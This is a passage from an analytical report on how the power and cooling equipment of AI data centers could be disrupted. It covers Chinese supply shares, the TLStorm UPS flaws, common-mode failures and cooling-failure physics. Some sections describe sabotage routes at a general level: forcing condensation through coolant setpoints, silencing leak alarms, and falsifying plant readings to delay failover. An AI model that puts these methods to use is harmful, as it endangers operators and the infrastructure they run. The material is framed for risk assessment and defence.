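The closest available substitute for data on UPS units and rack power supplies is customs data on rectifiers and inverters, the devices they are built around. China's share of American rectifier imports fell from 55 percent in 2020 to 33 percent in 2024. Its share of inverter imports fell from 49 percent to 19 percent in 2023, then rose to 29 percent in 2024. Both categories include equipment for many other uses, such as solar farms, so these figures don't measure China's share of UPS imports.

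The online book The Machine Behind AI lists Schneider Electric, Vertiv, Eaton, ABB/Hitachi Energy and the Chinese company Huawei as the five largest brands of data center UPS units worldwide, with a combined 40 to 42 percent of the market. If the list runs from largest to smallest, Huawei has at most about 8 percent. In North America, Mitsubishi Electric replaces Huawei in the top five. The book compiles figures from other sources. Companies outside the top five have almost 60 percent of the world market, and some of them may be Chinese.

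World market share figures also cover banks, hospitals, telephone exchanges and ordinary cloud sites. Huawei's share of AI clusters could be much lower, particularly because many AI training sites have no UPS for their computers. There appears to be no comparable public ranking for rack power supplies.

Chinese brands can also rank high in sales while imports from China fall. Chinese companies supplied about 40 percent of the inverters sold in the United States in 2025, according to Utility Dive. The value of China's inverter exports to the United States fell by 34 percent between 2022 and 2025 as tax credits drew assembly to American factories. Inverters that Chinese companies make outside China count toward their brands' sales but not toward China's exports.

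The reverse happens when a Western company manufactures in China. The commission's clearest example is the wind industry. Only 8 percent of US imports of wind turbine components come directly from China, but Vestas, Siemens Gamesa and General Electric have increasingly bought the housings that hold a turbine's generating machinery from their own Chinese factories. The commission gives no such breakdown for UPS makers, so although Western companies top the UPS ranking, it doesn't show where their units are made.

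The Chinese share is very large further down the supply chain. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, more than 90 percent of power electronics, battery technology, control components and electronic sensors contain at least one critical component from China. At that rate, almost every AI data center has Chinese parts in its power equipment. But the figure covers parts with very different risks, from capacitors to communications chips.

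Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026) states that Chinese manufacturers produce 70 to 90 percent of essential grid components, including inverters, batteries and control systems. China's share of what other countries buy is lower, because China installs much of this equipment on its own grid.

### Cooling

Cooling has the least data. The coalition counts cooling systems together with chips, networking gear and cabling and gives no separate share for China. Servers and chips cost so much more than chillers that the total can't be used to work out who makes the chillers.

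In Southeast Asia, non-Chinese brands dominate coolant distribution units, which contain the pumps and controller, and the quick-release couplings that connect racks to the pipes, according to a Bank of America analyst in KrASIA's *Chinese suppliers set to gain from global AI boom despite trade tensions*. The analyst says Chinese companies have a large role in the rack-side pipes and manifolds, which have no processor.

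Bank of America expects liquid cooling to rise from about 30 percent of new AI installations to 70 percent by 2030, and its analyst expects Chinese cooling exports to grow. Mint names one Chinese cooling company, Shenzhen Envicool Technology, as a beneficiary, alongside Taiwan's Delta, Asia Vital Components and Auras. Mint does not break down Envicool's sales by country, and the company's 244 percent share price growth in 2025 reflects investors' hopes more than its presence in data centers.

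### Where the equipment goes

At large American sites, the evidence of Chinese equipment is strongest for transformers and batteries. In China Daily's *Chinese firms unfazed by US grid equipment curbs* (2026), leading Chinese power-equipment makers said that little of their revenue comes directly from the United States. They were responding to an August 2026 executive order that could restrict their sales, so they had a reason to reassure investors, and China Daily is owned by the Chinese state. Even if their statement is true, a company could earn little of its revenue from the United States and still supply a large share of the transformers at a few American campuses.

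China exported $37.4 billion of power equipment in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024, and sales to emerging economies led the increase, according to Caixin's *China’s Power Equipment Exports Jump 26%* (2026). *China’s Power-Equipment Makers Ride AI Infrastructure Boom* (Zhao, Fan and Wang, 2026) describes Chinese makers as increasingly part of the global data center build-out but held back by barriers in some major markets.

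Among the main regions outside China, Southeast Asia probably has the highest share of Chinese-made data center equipment, though nobody has measured it. KrASIA reports that Chinese internet companies are building AI data centers there because of cheaper electricity and restrictions on importing advanced chips into China. These companies have less reason than an American developer to avoid Chinese suppliers. Chinese equipment also poses a different risk in their data centers, because the Chinese government already has power over the owners.

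Published information on Europe and the Gulf covers general trade and does not separate equipment for data centers from equipment for solar farms or city substations. Yicai Global's *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom* names Southeast Asia, Europe, the Middle East and Africa as major destinations for Chinese transformers. A Chinese industry official told Yicai that the country makes about 60 percent of the world's transformers. Qi's *China's power equipment firms ride AI-driven boom* cites Middle Eastern megaprojects as a source of demand. Non-Chinese makers are competing for the same buyers. HD Hyundai Electric reported rising European demand as American cloud companies invested in Finland, Germany and Britain, and continued strong demand in the Middle East.

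### Why buyers choose Chinese equipment

Buyers choose Chinese transformers mainly because they arrive sooner. Before 2020, a high-power transformer took 24 to 30 months to arrive, and some buyers now wait as long as five years, according to The Standard. AI developers want to finish a site in under 18 months, which is shorter than even the pre-2020 wait.

Other estimates of the wait for transformers are a little lower. *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports a Department of Energy estimate of about three to four years for large transformers. NERC put the average wait for transformers in 2024 at about 120 weeks, with large ones taking up to 210. The smaller transformers used for local distribution took three to six months in 2019 and one to two years or longer by 2024. Backup generators have also become slow to obtain. The Chinese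 business outlet Jiemian reports waits of 12 to 18 months at some non-Chinese suppliers and a sharp rise in China's generator exports in 2025.

Few buyers can avoid the wait by ordering from an American factory. Domestic plants met only 20 percent of American demand for large power transformers in 2025 and about half of the demand for distribution transformers, according to RMI's *Solving the Gridlock*. Factories in allied countries also have long queues. HD Hyundai Electric's order backlog grew 23 percent in the first half of 2026, to $8.5 billion. Crusoe, which is building OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, has refurbished transformers from closed power plants to make up for the shortage.

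The shortage of power transformers may be easing. Wood Mackenzie estimated that supply would fall 30 percent short of American demand in 2025, according to Industrial News' *Can the US catch up to transformer demand?* The consultancy's estimate for 2026 is 15 percent, though it expects restrictions on Chinese units to worsen the shortage. It has not published a typical delivery time for Chinese makers, so it is unclear how many months a developer saves by ordering from them.

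Price matters less for transformers. RMI estimates that American-made ones cost 10 to 25 percent more than imports. Electrical equipment makes up less than 10 percent of a data center's cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*. Even if all of it carried the full 25 percent premium, importing it would cut the project's cost by only about 2 percent, but one late transformer can delay the whole site. Of the 12 gigawatts of American data center capacity due in 2026, only about a third was under construction when Tom's Hardware reported.

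China supplies roughly 80 percent of the world's lithium-ion cells, and American factories cannot yet match its prices or volume, according to Canary Media. Chinese makers can also absorb some of the tariffs. Bank of America estimates that their profit margins on exported storage systems are three to five times those on domestic sales. American capacity to assemble complete storage systems grew from 7 gigawatt-hours in 2023 to about 70 by early 2026, but domestic cell factories can supply only about a third of the American market.

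Relying on Chinese factories is a risk even when the equipment has no remote connection. In October 2024, China cut off the American drone maker Skydio from batteries that a Japanese company's subsidiary made in China, because Skydio had sold drones to Taiwan's fire agency. Skydio had to ship one battery with each drone instead of three. A similar cutoff could delay new AI data centers and leave operators waiting to replace failed transformers or batteries, though it would not stop a cluster that is already running.

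## Could power equipment be used to stop or damage an AI cluster?

Bad firmware or a bad command in power equipment could stop an AI cluster for a while. There is less evidence that either could cause lasting damage, and most of it comes from accidents and laboratory tests, not attacks.

Owners care most about how long an outage lasts. In a brief outage, the machines survive and power returns within minutes or hours. A long outage lasts days or months, usually because fire or an electrical fault has destroyed equipment that takes time to replace. Long outages can also happen without physical damage. If corrupted firmware left a few hundred controllers unable to start, engineers might have to reload them one at a time before the site could run again.

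### UPS units

Current passes through a large UPS, so the unit's control software alone can cut the supply. Faulty firmware could switch off the output while the grid is working normally, and every computer behind the unit would lose power at once. Other faults might go unnoticed until the next grid failure. For example, a unit could show a full charge when the battery is nearly flat, or fail to move the load to the battery when the grid dips. None of these faults would destroy the computers, and technicians can use a bypass switch to route power around the unit as long as the grid or the generators are supplying power.

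Physical damage is harder to cause, but there is one well-documented demonstration. In March 2022 the security company Armis disclosed three vulnerabilities in Smart-UPS units from APC, a subsidiary of the French company Schneider Electric. Armis' *TLStorm* explains that two of them affected the link between newer units and Schneider's cloud service. The third was a design flaw in which the units did not properly check that a firmware update came from the maker. An attacker could take over a unit from the internet without the owner clicking on anything. In its laboratory, Armis used the flaws to set a unit on fire remotely.

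Schneider has only partly fixed the flaws. Armis reported them on October 31, 2021, and the company published its advisory, Schneider Electric's *SEVD-2022-067-02* (2022), the following March. The firmware updates fix the two connection flaws but are only a "partial remediation" for the update flaw, which they make harder to exploit. Schneider offers no update for models it had already phased out and advises owners to replace them. On some models, the update also disabled firmware installation through the network card until a future release, which inconvenienced administrators but closed one remote route to the firmware.

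Schneider also pointed out that its units meet safety standards whose tests include deliberately breaking components. That does not contradict Armis's findings, because a unit can destroy itself without endangering anything next to it. Armis sells security products and had an interest in a dramatic result, but Schneider's advisory confirms that the flaws exist.

TLStorm has limited bearing on AI sites. The affected models all belong to the Smart-UPS range, which Armis says is used in data centers but also in server rooms, medical facilities and homes. The central UPS units at large data centers are typically 2 to 5 megawatts each, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, and Armis did not test units of that size. TLStorm also involved vulnerabilities in a Western product rather than tampering. Still, Armis's findings show that a UPS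 with a cloud link and weak firmware checks can be destroyed remotely, whoever made it.

Attackers already look for such units. In the same month as the Armis disclosure, CISA and the US Department of Energy warned that hackers were getting into various internet-connected UPS devices (Industrial Cyber, *CISA, DOE warn that hackers are gaining access*). CISA's *Schneider Electric APC Easy UPS Online Monitoring Software (Update A)* describes flaws in another Schneider product, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and publicly available attack code. Armis also cites the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, in which hackers got into UPS units along with many other devices and caused a widespread blackout.

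### Batteries

The battery-management system disconnects the cells if they get too hot or too full. A false disconnect command would leave the UPS without a reserve, which would matter only when the grid failed. Firmware that failed to enforce its own limits would be more dangerous, because overcharged lithium cells can overheat and burn. There is no publicly known case of a remote command starting such a fire in a data center. Whether it could happen depends largely on whether the battery has protection that doesn't rely on the same software.

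An accidental fire in South Korea shows how serious such damage could be. On September 26, 2025, lithium-ion batteries caught fire at the Daejeon center of the National Information Resources Service, which hosts the South Korean government's computer systems. The center was moving its UPS batteries to the basement because a 2022 fire at another data center had alerted it to the danger. According to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), which reports the state auditor's findings, subcontractors without the required registration did the work. They did not fully cut the power to the battery racks or properly insulate the cable ends, and the auditor presumes that sparks between two racks started the fire. According to ESS News' *South Korea hit by ‘digital Pearl Harbor’*, the batteries came from the South Korean company LG Energy Solution, and the fire burned for almost 22 hours.

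Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway* reported that the fire destroyed all 384 UPS batteries. The fire also destroyed 96 government systems in the same computer room. The newspaper's *Financial Services Restored* reported that the batteries stood 60 centimeters from the servers, without adequate partitions between the power room and the server room. One of the lost systems was a cloud drive holding 858 terabytes of officials' work files, which the government considered virtually unrecoverable.

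Most of the systems that went down had not burned. Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery* reported that only 110 of the center's 647 systems were working again a week after the fire. Full recovery took 95 days. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reported that the center first put the damage at 59.7 billion won, but that the auditor's figure, which includes social costs, was 351.1 billion won (about $260 million at the newspaper's exchange rate).

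Poor preparation caused part of the delay. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) found that only 28 of the 647 systems had a standby server elsewhere, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did. The recovery plan had no target times, so staff started with the most damaged computer rooms instead of the most important systems. Twelve of the 58 top-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore.

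An AI company could avoid some of these losses by keeping copies of its checkpoints in another building, but the chips would be harder to replace. Training halls without UPS units have fewer batteries that could burn, but any batteries in the racks are much less than 60 centimeters from the chips. A rack battery holds far less energy than a room full of UPS batteries, so a fire would start smaller.

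On December 3, 2026, a committee of South Korea's science ministry approved mandatory safety procedures for installing, replacing and moving major data center equipment, according to Telecompaper's *Korea tightens data centre safety requirements following battery fire* (2026). The procedures address the careless work that caused the Daejeon fire, but they would do less against faulty battery firmware.

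### Breakers and transformers

A false command to open the right circuit breaker would black out a whole hall at once but would not damage the breaker. Staff could close it again after checking that no real fault had tripped it, which might take minutes or several hours.

A breaker that stays closed during a short circuit is more dangerous, because it lets a very large current flow through equipment that can carry it only briefly. When a high-voltage line failed in July 2026 on the network of Dominion, the utility that serves Northern Virginia, the fault current reached 28,800 amperes, according to the utility's preliminary findings in Wharton's *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026). The protection system cleared the fault in two to three cycles, or 33 to 50 milliseconds. A relay with corrupted settings could let such a current flow for much longer. A breaker further upstream would normally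 open instead, but it would open later and black out a larger part of the site. Corrupted settings do no damage until a short circuit happens.

A conventional transformer takes few commands, mainly to adjust its voltage and run its cooling fans. A wrong voltage adjustment could push the supply outside the range the computers tolerate, and protective equipment would then disconnect them or switch them to batteries. To destroy the transformer, someone would have to overheat it while its alarms and protective relays failed to respond. The solid-state transformers in some newer designs would be more vulnerable to attack, because software controls their switches.

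A destroyed transformer could cause the longest outage. Large replacements take so long to arrive that a site without a spare might have to run at reduced power for years. No laboratory appears to have published a test like Armis' on a data center's breakers or transformers, so the argument that these failures could happen is based on how the equipment works.

### Common-mode failure

Data centers protect against power loss mainly by duplicating equipment. Many have two separate power feeds, each able to carry the whole load, so the computers lose power only if both fail. Engineers calculate the reliability of this design by assuming that the feeds fail independently.

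Suppose each power feed has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing in any given hour. A site with one feed would lose power about once every 14 months. With two independent feeds, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million, so this would happen about once every 11,400 years.

A common-mode failure is the simultaneous failure of units meant to back each other up, from one shared cause such as the same firmware. Let *p* be the chance that a feed fails in a given hour, and β the share of those failures that come from a cause common to both feeds. The chance of losing both is then approximately

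β*p* + (1 − β)²*p*²

If only one failure in a hundred has a shared cause, β is 0.01 and the chance of losing both feeds is about one in a million per hour, or about once in 114 years. That is a hundred times the rate calculated by assuming that all failures are independent.

If both power feeds respond to the same command, the second feed does not protect against it. The chance of losing both is then the chance that somebody sends the command, which cannot be estimated from records of past breakdowns. An attacker could also choose the worst moment, such as a grid failure or the last days of a training run.

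Identical equipment can fail together without an attacker, as the 40 oscillating UPS units did. Buying from two brands helps only if they do not share the faulty part. The two TLStorm connection flaws arose because APC misused a software library from another company, Mocana. Armis later found five more vulnerabilities from similar misuse of that library in Aruba and Avaya network switches. Operators often use such switches to isolate equipment like a UPS from the rest of the network, so a UPS and the switch isolating it could have related flaws.

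### The Northern Virginia load losses

Equipment at separate companies can also fail together from the same cause if it follows similar rules. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia. Automatic controls tried several times to reconnect the line, but the fault remained. The voltage in the area dropped six times in 82 seconds, to between 25 and 40 percent of normal, for no more than 66 milliseconds at a time. About 1,500 megawatts of data center load disconnected from the grid.

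NERC found that the data centers' own protection and controls had moved this load to backup power, and that the utility had not disconnected any of it. Some owners used a scheme that counts voltage disturbances. After a set number within a set time, typically three within a minute, it moves the site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. When the third drop came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts left the grid and did not return for hours.

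The scheme makes sense for each site, since a grid that has dipped three times in a minute may well fail altogether. The problem was that many sites had similar settings, so one broken part on a power line triggered the scheme at all of them together, without anyone sending a command. Someone able to change such settings at many sites at once could cause the same thing deliberately.

Accounts differ on how close the grid came to a blackout. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* said the surplus power could have led to blackouts across the state if operators had not acted quickly. NERC wrote that the frequency did not rise enough to cause concern and that the voltage, though operators had to bring it down, did not reach levels that threatened reliability. NERC was more worried about what would happen as data centers grew.

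Two similar events have followed. About 1,500 megawatts left the grid in February 2025, and about 3,800 megawatts left on July 22, 2026, the largest such loss in the history of PJM, the region's grid operator. The 2026 event began when a conductor pulled out of its fitting, apparently because a joint with badly tightened bolts had overheated. According to PJM, 2,970 megawatts of load left first. This drop raised the grid's voltage, which caused a second group of data centers to leave. PJM's load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts in about a minute, according to Wharton's presentation. The customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes, much faster than in 2024.

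All this load moved to backup power, so the computers presumably kept running. But the events show how easily a whole region can come to depend on its batteries and generators at once. If a hidden fault had disabled those, the broken line would have stopped the computers too. A training hall without a UPS would have had no batteries to switch to.

PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said that the data centers were disconnecting too early. A fix would require them to stay connected through short disturbances, an ability called ride-through. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit its first standards for large computing loads by December 31, 2026, but PJM doesn't expect minimum ride-through requirements until 2027.

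### What a stop costs

In a power cut, a training cluster loses the work done since its last checkpoint and the time it takes to restart. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on faster recovery, reports that very large runs commonly save a checkpoint every 100 steps, with each step taking about 20 seconds. That is one checkpoint about every 33 minutes, so a power cut at a random moment loses about 17 minutes of work on average.

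*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that restarting training on 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, takes up to 10 minutes. Including the lost work, the delay is nearly half an hour. It would probably be longer after a power cut, because Meta measured a restart after the failure of a single GPU or server, when almost every other machine was still running. After a power cut, the servers and cooling also have to start up, and staff will want to know the cause before they switch everything back on.

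Smaller runs can lose more time per stop if they save checkpoints less often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzed a run on 504 GPUs in which 23 abnormal stops wasted an average of 0.98 hours of training each. Checkpoints were 2.2 hours apart in one phase of that run.

Rental prices give a rough value for the idle chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) puts the median advertised price of the newest generation at $5.45 per GPU-hour in November 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that actual transactions for the H100, an older Nvidia chip that many clusters still use, averaged about $2.74 per GPU-hour in October on one index. The table applies these prices to a cluster of 100,000 chips.

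| Length of stop | GPU-hours lost | H100s at $2.74 | Newest chips at $5.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50,000 | $0.14 million | $0.27 million |
| 8 hours | 800,000 | $2.2 million | $4.4 million |
| 1 day | 2.4 million | $6.6 million | $13.1 million |
| 30 days | 72 million | $197 million | $392 million |
| 95 days, as in Daejeon | 228 million | $625 million | $1.24 billion |

These figures leave out the cost of replacing burned equipment and the commercial cost of releasing a model late. They also overstate some losses, because idle chips use less electricity and an owner may pay less per hour than a renter. At a site that serves customers, the service interruption could cost more than the idle chips.

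Large training runs routinely recover from brief stops. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs suffers a failure every 18 minutes. If each failure stops the whole cluster for 10 minutes, only 44 percent of the time is left for training. A single half-hour power cut would add little to that lost time, and it would be unusual. Meta recorded 678 unexpected interruptions in a run on about 32,000 GPUs and attributed two of them to cooling. Its list has no category for building power, though a power fault could be among the 38 system reboots.

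Meta's method for handling ordinary failures would not help much against a power failure across the whole site. Meta divides the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each training its own copy of the model, and places different groups in different data center buildings. When a GPU fails, only its group stops, which raises useful training time to 80 percent. A blackout in one building would stop the groups there, but a single command that made the power equipment in every building shut off would stop them all.

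### What limits the harm

A fuse melts when the current is too high, whatever the firmware does. Temperature switches and pressure vents can also work without software. These protections make fires and explosions less likely, and they are the main reason to doubt that a bad command would usually destroy equipment. They do not stop a unit from switching off. They also help only if they are separate from the firmware, so a temperature limit that exists only in the battery-management system's firmware does not protect against that firmware.

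Generator power usually reaches the computers through the same switchgear and UPS units as grid power. If those units have shut down, the generators will not help until somebody bypasses the units. Generators and transfer switches also have their own controllers, which could have the same kinds of flaws.

Bypass switches and on-site staff are the best remedy for a brief stop. An electrician can route power around a failed UPS or close a breaker by hand, regardless of remote commands. Recovery time depends on the number of units. A 200-megawatt hall with central UPS units of 2 to 5 megawatts would have 40 to 100 of them, and technicians would have to work through them in a safe order. A few people could do that within hours if the site has manual switches and the staff have practiced. The computers would then run on grid power without battery protection until engineers had cleaned or replaced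 the units.

Remote sabotage of this kind would probably also work only once, because the owner would look for the cause of the first unexplained shutdown and cut the equipment's outside connections. An attacker who could stop the cluster for half an hour every hour would halve its output, but few owners would leave the connection open long enough for that. The threat is greatest where a single stop at a chosen moment would matter, or where the first stop also destroys something.

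A government willing to destroy a data center could also attack it physically. In March 2026, drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates, according to WilmerHale. Sabotaging power equipment would be less certain to cause lasting damage, but it could reach a site far from any battlefield, and the owner might at first mistake it for an ordinary fault.

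## Could cooling and building-management systems be used to stop an AI cluster?

A bad command to the cooling equipment could stop a liquid-cooled AI cluster within minutes, or within seconds if it shut off the pumps beside the racks. The chips would probably survive, because they switch themselves off when they get too hot. A cooling failure can still last longer than a power cut, because a large cooling plant is slow to restart. In 2025, one cooling accident kept a data center's main customer offline for more than 10 hours.

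### How fast a rack heats up

Suppose the pumps keep moving water through a rack, but the water no longer gives up its heat to the building's cooling loop. The time before it gets too warm is

time = coolant mass × specific heat × allowed temperature rise ÷ power

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of a substance by 1°C, about 4,186 joules for water. If the loop holds 100 kilograms of water, the rack can tolerate a rise of 20°C and the computers give off 130 kilowatts, the water reaches that limit about 64 seconds after heat removal stops (100 × 4,186 × 20 ÷ 130,000).

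The table repeats the calculation for the rack powers on Nvidia's roadmap. The last column gives the water flow needed to remove the heat if the water warms by 10°C in the rack.

| Rack power | Time for 100 kg of water to warm by 20°C | Normal flow at a 10°C rise |
|---|---|---|
| 130 kW | 64 seconds | 3.1 kg per second |
| 145 kW | 58 seconds | 3.5 kg per second |
| 330 kW | 25 seconds | 7.9 kg per second |
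| 570 kW | 15 seconds | 13.6 kg per second |
| 1,000 kW | 8 seconds | 23.9 kg per second |

The 100 kilograms of water is an assumption, and a more powerful rack would normally have a larger loop. A one-megawatt rack would need about 720 kilograms to last a full minute.

If the pumps stop, the chips heat up much faster, because the water in the pipes and the coolant distribution unit no longer reaches them. Each chip then heats only its own cold plate and the little water inside it. Assuming a plausible half a kilogram of copper and 50 grams of water, the plate absorbs about 400 joules per degree, so a 1,000-watt chip would warm it by 20°C in about eight seconds.

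A cooling failure further from the chips leaves more time before they overheat. If the chillers stop but every pump keeps running, the whole building loop has to warm up first. In a 100-megawatt hall with 1,000 tonnes of water in the loop, a 10°C rise takes about seven minutes. Some sites keep tanks of chilled water to extend this time.

The risk depends partly on which equipment has backup power. If the computers have a UPS and the pumps do not, a grid failure stops the cooling while the computers keep running. The pumps would stay off until the generators took over, and the racks could overheat before then. At a training site where neither has a UPS, the computers and pumps stop together, which is safer for the chips.

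### What the chips do by themselves

AI chips contain temperature sensors. When a chip reaches its temperature limit, it slows its clock to give off less heat. If the temperature keeps climbing, the chip or its server cuts the power. These limits are set in the server hardware and firmware, which the building-management system cannot change. An intruder who controlled every pump and chiller on the site therefore could not make the chips run past these limits, and would normally also have to break into the servers to destroy the chips with heat.

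An attack on the cooling would probably stop the training run. If the chips shut down without warning, the run loses the work done since its last checkpoint, as in a power cut. If the chillers fail and staff have several minutes to respond, they can save a checkpoint and stop the run with almost no lost work, but they can't restart until the cooling recovers.

A slowdown could waste as much computing time as a shutdown and be harder to notice. Halving the water flow through a rack that keeps drawing the same power doubles the temperature rise across it, from 10°C to 20°C in the example above. Some chips might then reach their temperature limit and slow down. In training, each chip usually waits for the others at every step, so a few slow racks can hold back thousands of others. A 10 percent slowdown for 30 days wastes as much computing time as a three-day stop. Operators who track each chip's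 speed and temperature would probably find the affected racks quickly, though they might suspect a clogged filter or a worn pump before sabotage.

The chips' built-in temperature limits may not protect other parts in the rack, such as optical links and power supplies, which have their own tolerances. Heat generally shortens the life of electronics, so repeated overheating that never triggered a shutdown could raise the failure rate for months afterwards.

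### Condensation, pressure and water chemistry

Cooling water that is too cold can also damage servers, and a chip's heat protection does not prevent this. Moisture condenses on any surface below the dew point, the temperature at which air can no longer hold all its water vapor. For air at 24°C and 50 percent relative humidity, the dew point is about 13°C. A coolant distribution unit normally keeps the water it sends to the racks warmer than the dew point. Someone who lowered the unit's target temperature to 10°C, or fed it a false humidity reading, could make water form on pipes and cold plates inside racks drawing hundreds of kilowatts. The water could cause a short circuit that destroys servers.

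This attack is limited because the unit cannot make the rack water colder than the building water. At a site that cools its racks with 30°C water, an attacker could not cause condensation without also controlling the chillers, and even then the building loop would take a long time to cool.

Pressure is a danger mainly when moving water stops suddenly. The largest surge equals the water's density times the speed of sound in the pipe times the speed of the flow. For water moving at two meters per second in a steel pipe, that is about 25 times atmospheric pressure, enough to burst a weak joint. But the surge reaches this size only if the valve closes before the pressure wave travels down the pipe and back, which takes about 0.16 seconds in a 100-meter pipe. Motorized valves usually take many seconds to close. Relief valves also open without any software, so a bad command would probably burst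 a pipe only if the system already had a weakness.

An intruder who silenced the leak alarms could keep staff from noticing a dripping coupling, which they would otherwise have fixed in ten minutes, until it flooded a row of racks.

Poor water chemistry damages a cooling loop over weeks or months. If the corrosion inhibitor runs low or bacteria grow in the loop, particles and slime can block the fine channels in the cold plates, and the metal can corrode. The owner may then have to flush the loop and replace the plates, which would take a long time across thousands of servers. A remote attacker could cause this only where a controller doses the chemicals or reports their levels. Where technicians test samples by hand, a careless contractor is a more likely cause.

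### Heat from another customer

In a shared data center, a customer could overheat its neighbors' equipment without access to the cooling controls. Suppose a hall holds 10,000 cubic meters of air and one customer's servers raise the heat output to a megawatt more than the cooling can remove. Warming that air by one degree takes about 12 million joules, so the hall would warm by 10°C in about two minutes, or somewhat longer because the racks and walls also absorb heat.

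Circuit breakers normally limit each customer to the power it has bought, so the method works only where the operator has sold more capacity than it can cool at once, or where part of the cooling plant is already out of service. It is a threat to a company that rents a few rows in someone else's data hall, but hardly to a cluster that fills its own building.

### Two accidents

No publicly reported attack appears to have stopped a data center through its cooling, so the best evidence of how such a failure unfolds comes from accidents.

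Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), a US physics laboratory, presented slides on an outage at its computing center in which a fault in the power equipment stopped the cooling. An inverter in one uninterruptible power supply blew, and all the chillers and water pumps shut down. The computers kept running and the room overheated, so staff began switching machines off. Engineers then used the bypass to connect the affected circuits directly to the utility's supply, restarted the chillers and pumps, and brought the computers back.

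The laboratory had three sets of chillers and pumps, and all three went down in a common-mode failure. The slides leave open why all three failed and why the UPS did not switch to the generators. Someone able to switch off that UPS remotely could presumably have caused the same outage without access to any cooling controller.

In the other accident, on November 28, 2025, a cooling failure at a data center in Aurora, Illinois, halted trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, for more than 10 hours. The site never lost power. CyrusOne, which owns the building, said staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, and the cooling system became overloaded (Bloomberg, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). According to CME, the first repair attempts made the problem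 worse, and several chillers then failed.

CME had a backup site near New York but chose not to switch to it because, based on its information, it expected a short outage. An intruder who could falsify readings from the cooling plant might prolong an outage by making it look nearly over, so that operators don't switch to a backup.

Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* classes the CME outage as a mechanical and thermal single-point failure, meaning one fault was enough to stop the service, and notes that CyrusOne added backup cooling afterwards. The outage hurt CyrusOne, which owns the building, as well as its customer CME. Goldman Sachs paused a planned $1.3 billion bond sale for CyrusOne, and Citigroup analysts noted that data center leases can let a tenant leave over faults such as poor cooling.

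The CME building houses an exchange, not an AI cluster, and its operator may have been unusually unprepared for the cold. But operators of any large site would recognize the order of events. They have to check tripped chillers before restarting them, and hurried repairs can break more chillers. For a cluster of 100,000 of the newest chips, 10 idle hours would cost about $5.5 million in rental value.

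### The attack on French supermarkets

Attackers have already remotely sabotaged cooling equipment in shops on a large scale. On the night of October 11 to 12, 2026, they changed the settings of refrigeration controllers across France. Al-Monitor's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* (2026) cites the foreign minister's figure of 700 targeted sites. According to Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026), the attackers switched on continuous defrosting and set the target temperature to 50°C, and a French news channel put the losses at several million euros.

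*French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* (Poireault, 2026) describes a store near Bordeaux where the freezer setting went from −22°C to 150°C. A technician saw several settings change every second, which suggests that the attackers used a script. Freezers defrost by warming their coils, so the controllers were carrying out an ordinary function at a destructive setting. *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français*, on the French developer site Developpez.com, mentions that some fires also started. It would be useful to know how, because fires caused by the attackers' commands would be much stronger evidence of lasting damage than spoiled food.

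The controllers named in the French government's alert were sold under the brands Danfoss, Copeland and Dixell, none of which is Chinese. Danfoss is a Danish company, and Copeland is an American company that owns Dixell, an Italian brand.

Accounts of the break-in agree that the controllers were reachable from the internet but differ on how the attackers then gained control. The security company DomainTools, in *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026), concluded that the devices still had their default settings and passwords, and called the method trivial. With a working password, the attackers needed no malware or firmware changes. French reports put more weight on outdated software. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Frigos piratés dans les supermarchés*, blames security flaws in Danfoss controllers that had been public for more than a year, and reports that the supermarket chains pointed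 to their maintenance contractors. Developpez.com reports that more than 1,300 of the control dashboards had been open to the internet for months and that 85 percent of them ran outdated software with known flaws. The attackers may have used both routes, since devices with outdated software often still have their default passwords.

France blames Iran for the attack, but others dispute this. On November 9 the French foreign minister accused Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the Paris prosecutor opened an investigation into the leaders of one of their cyber units, Shahid Kaveh. The prosecutor's office cited the use of Farsi and internet addresses linked to devices in Iran. A skilled attacker could fake both, although the investigators may have unpublished evidence. On November 4 two pro-Russian hacker groups had claimed the attack in a video, but DomainTools found that the details in it were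 already public. Romania's cybersecurity director said his country, which was hit in a second wave, did not suspect a state. If the method was as easy as DomainTools believes, many attackers could have used it.

The second wave, on the night of November 1 to 2, reached retailers in at least seven other European countries. French authorities also confirmed tampering with cold storage at three sites of the national blood service. The service lost no stored products, because a separate monitoring system caught the change.

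US agencies responded on November 5 by warning operators to secure cooling controllers, and singled out healthcare, transport, food and chemicals, according to Matishak's *Harden cooling systems now, feds warn critical infrastructure operators amid attacks* (2026). Experts cited in Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026) extended the concern to data centers.

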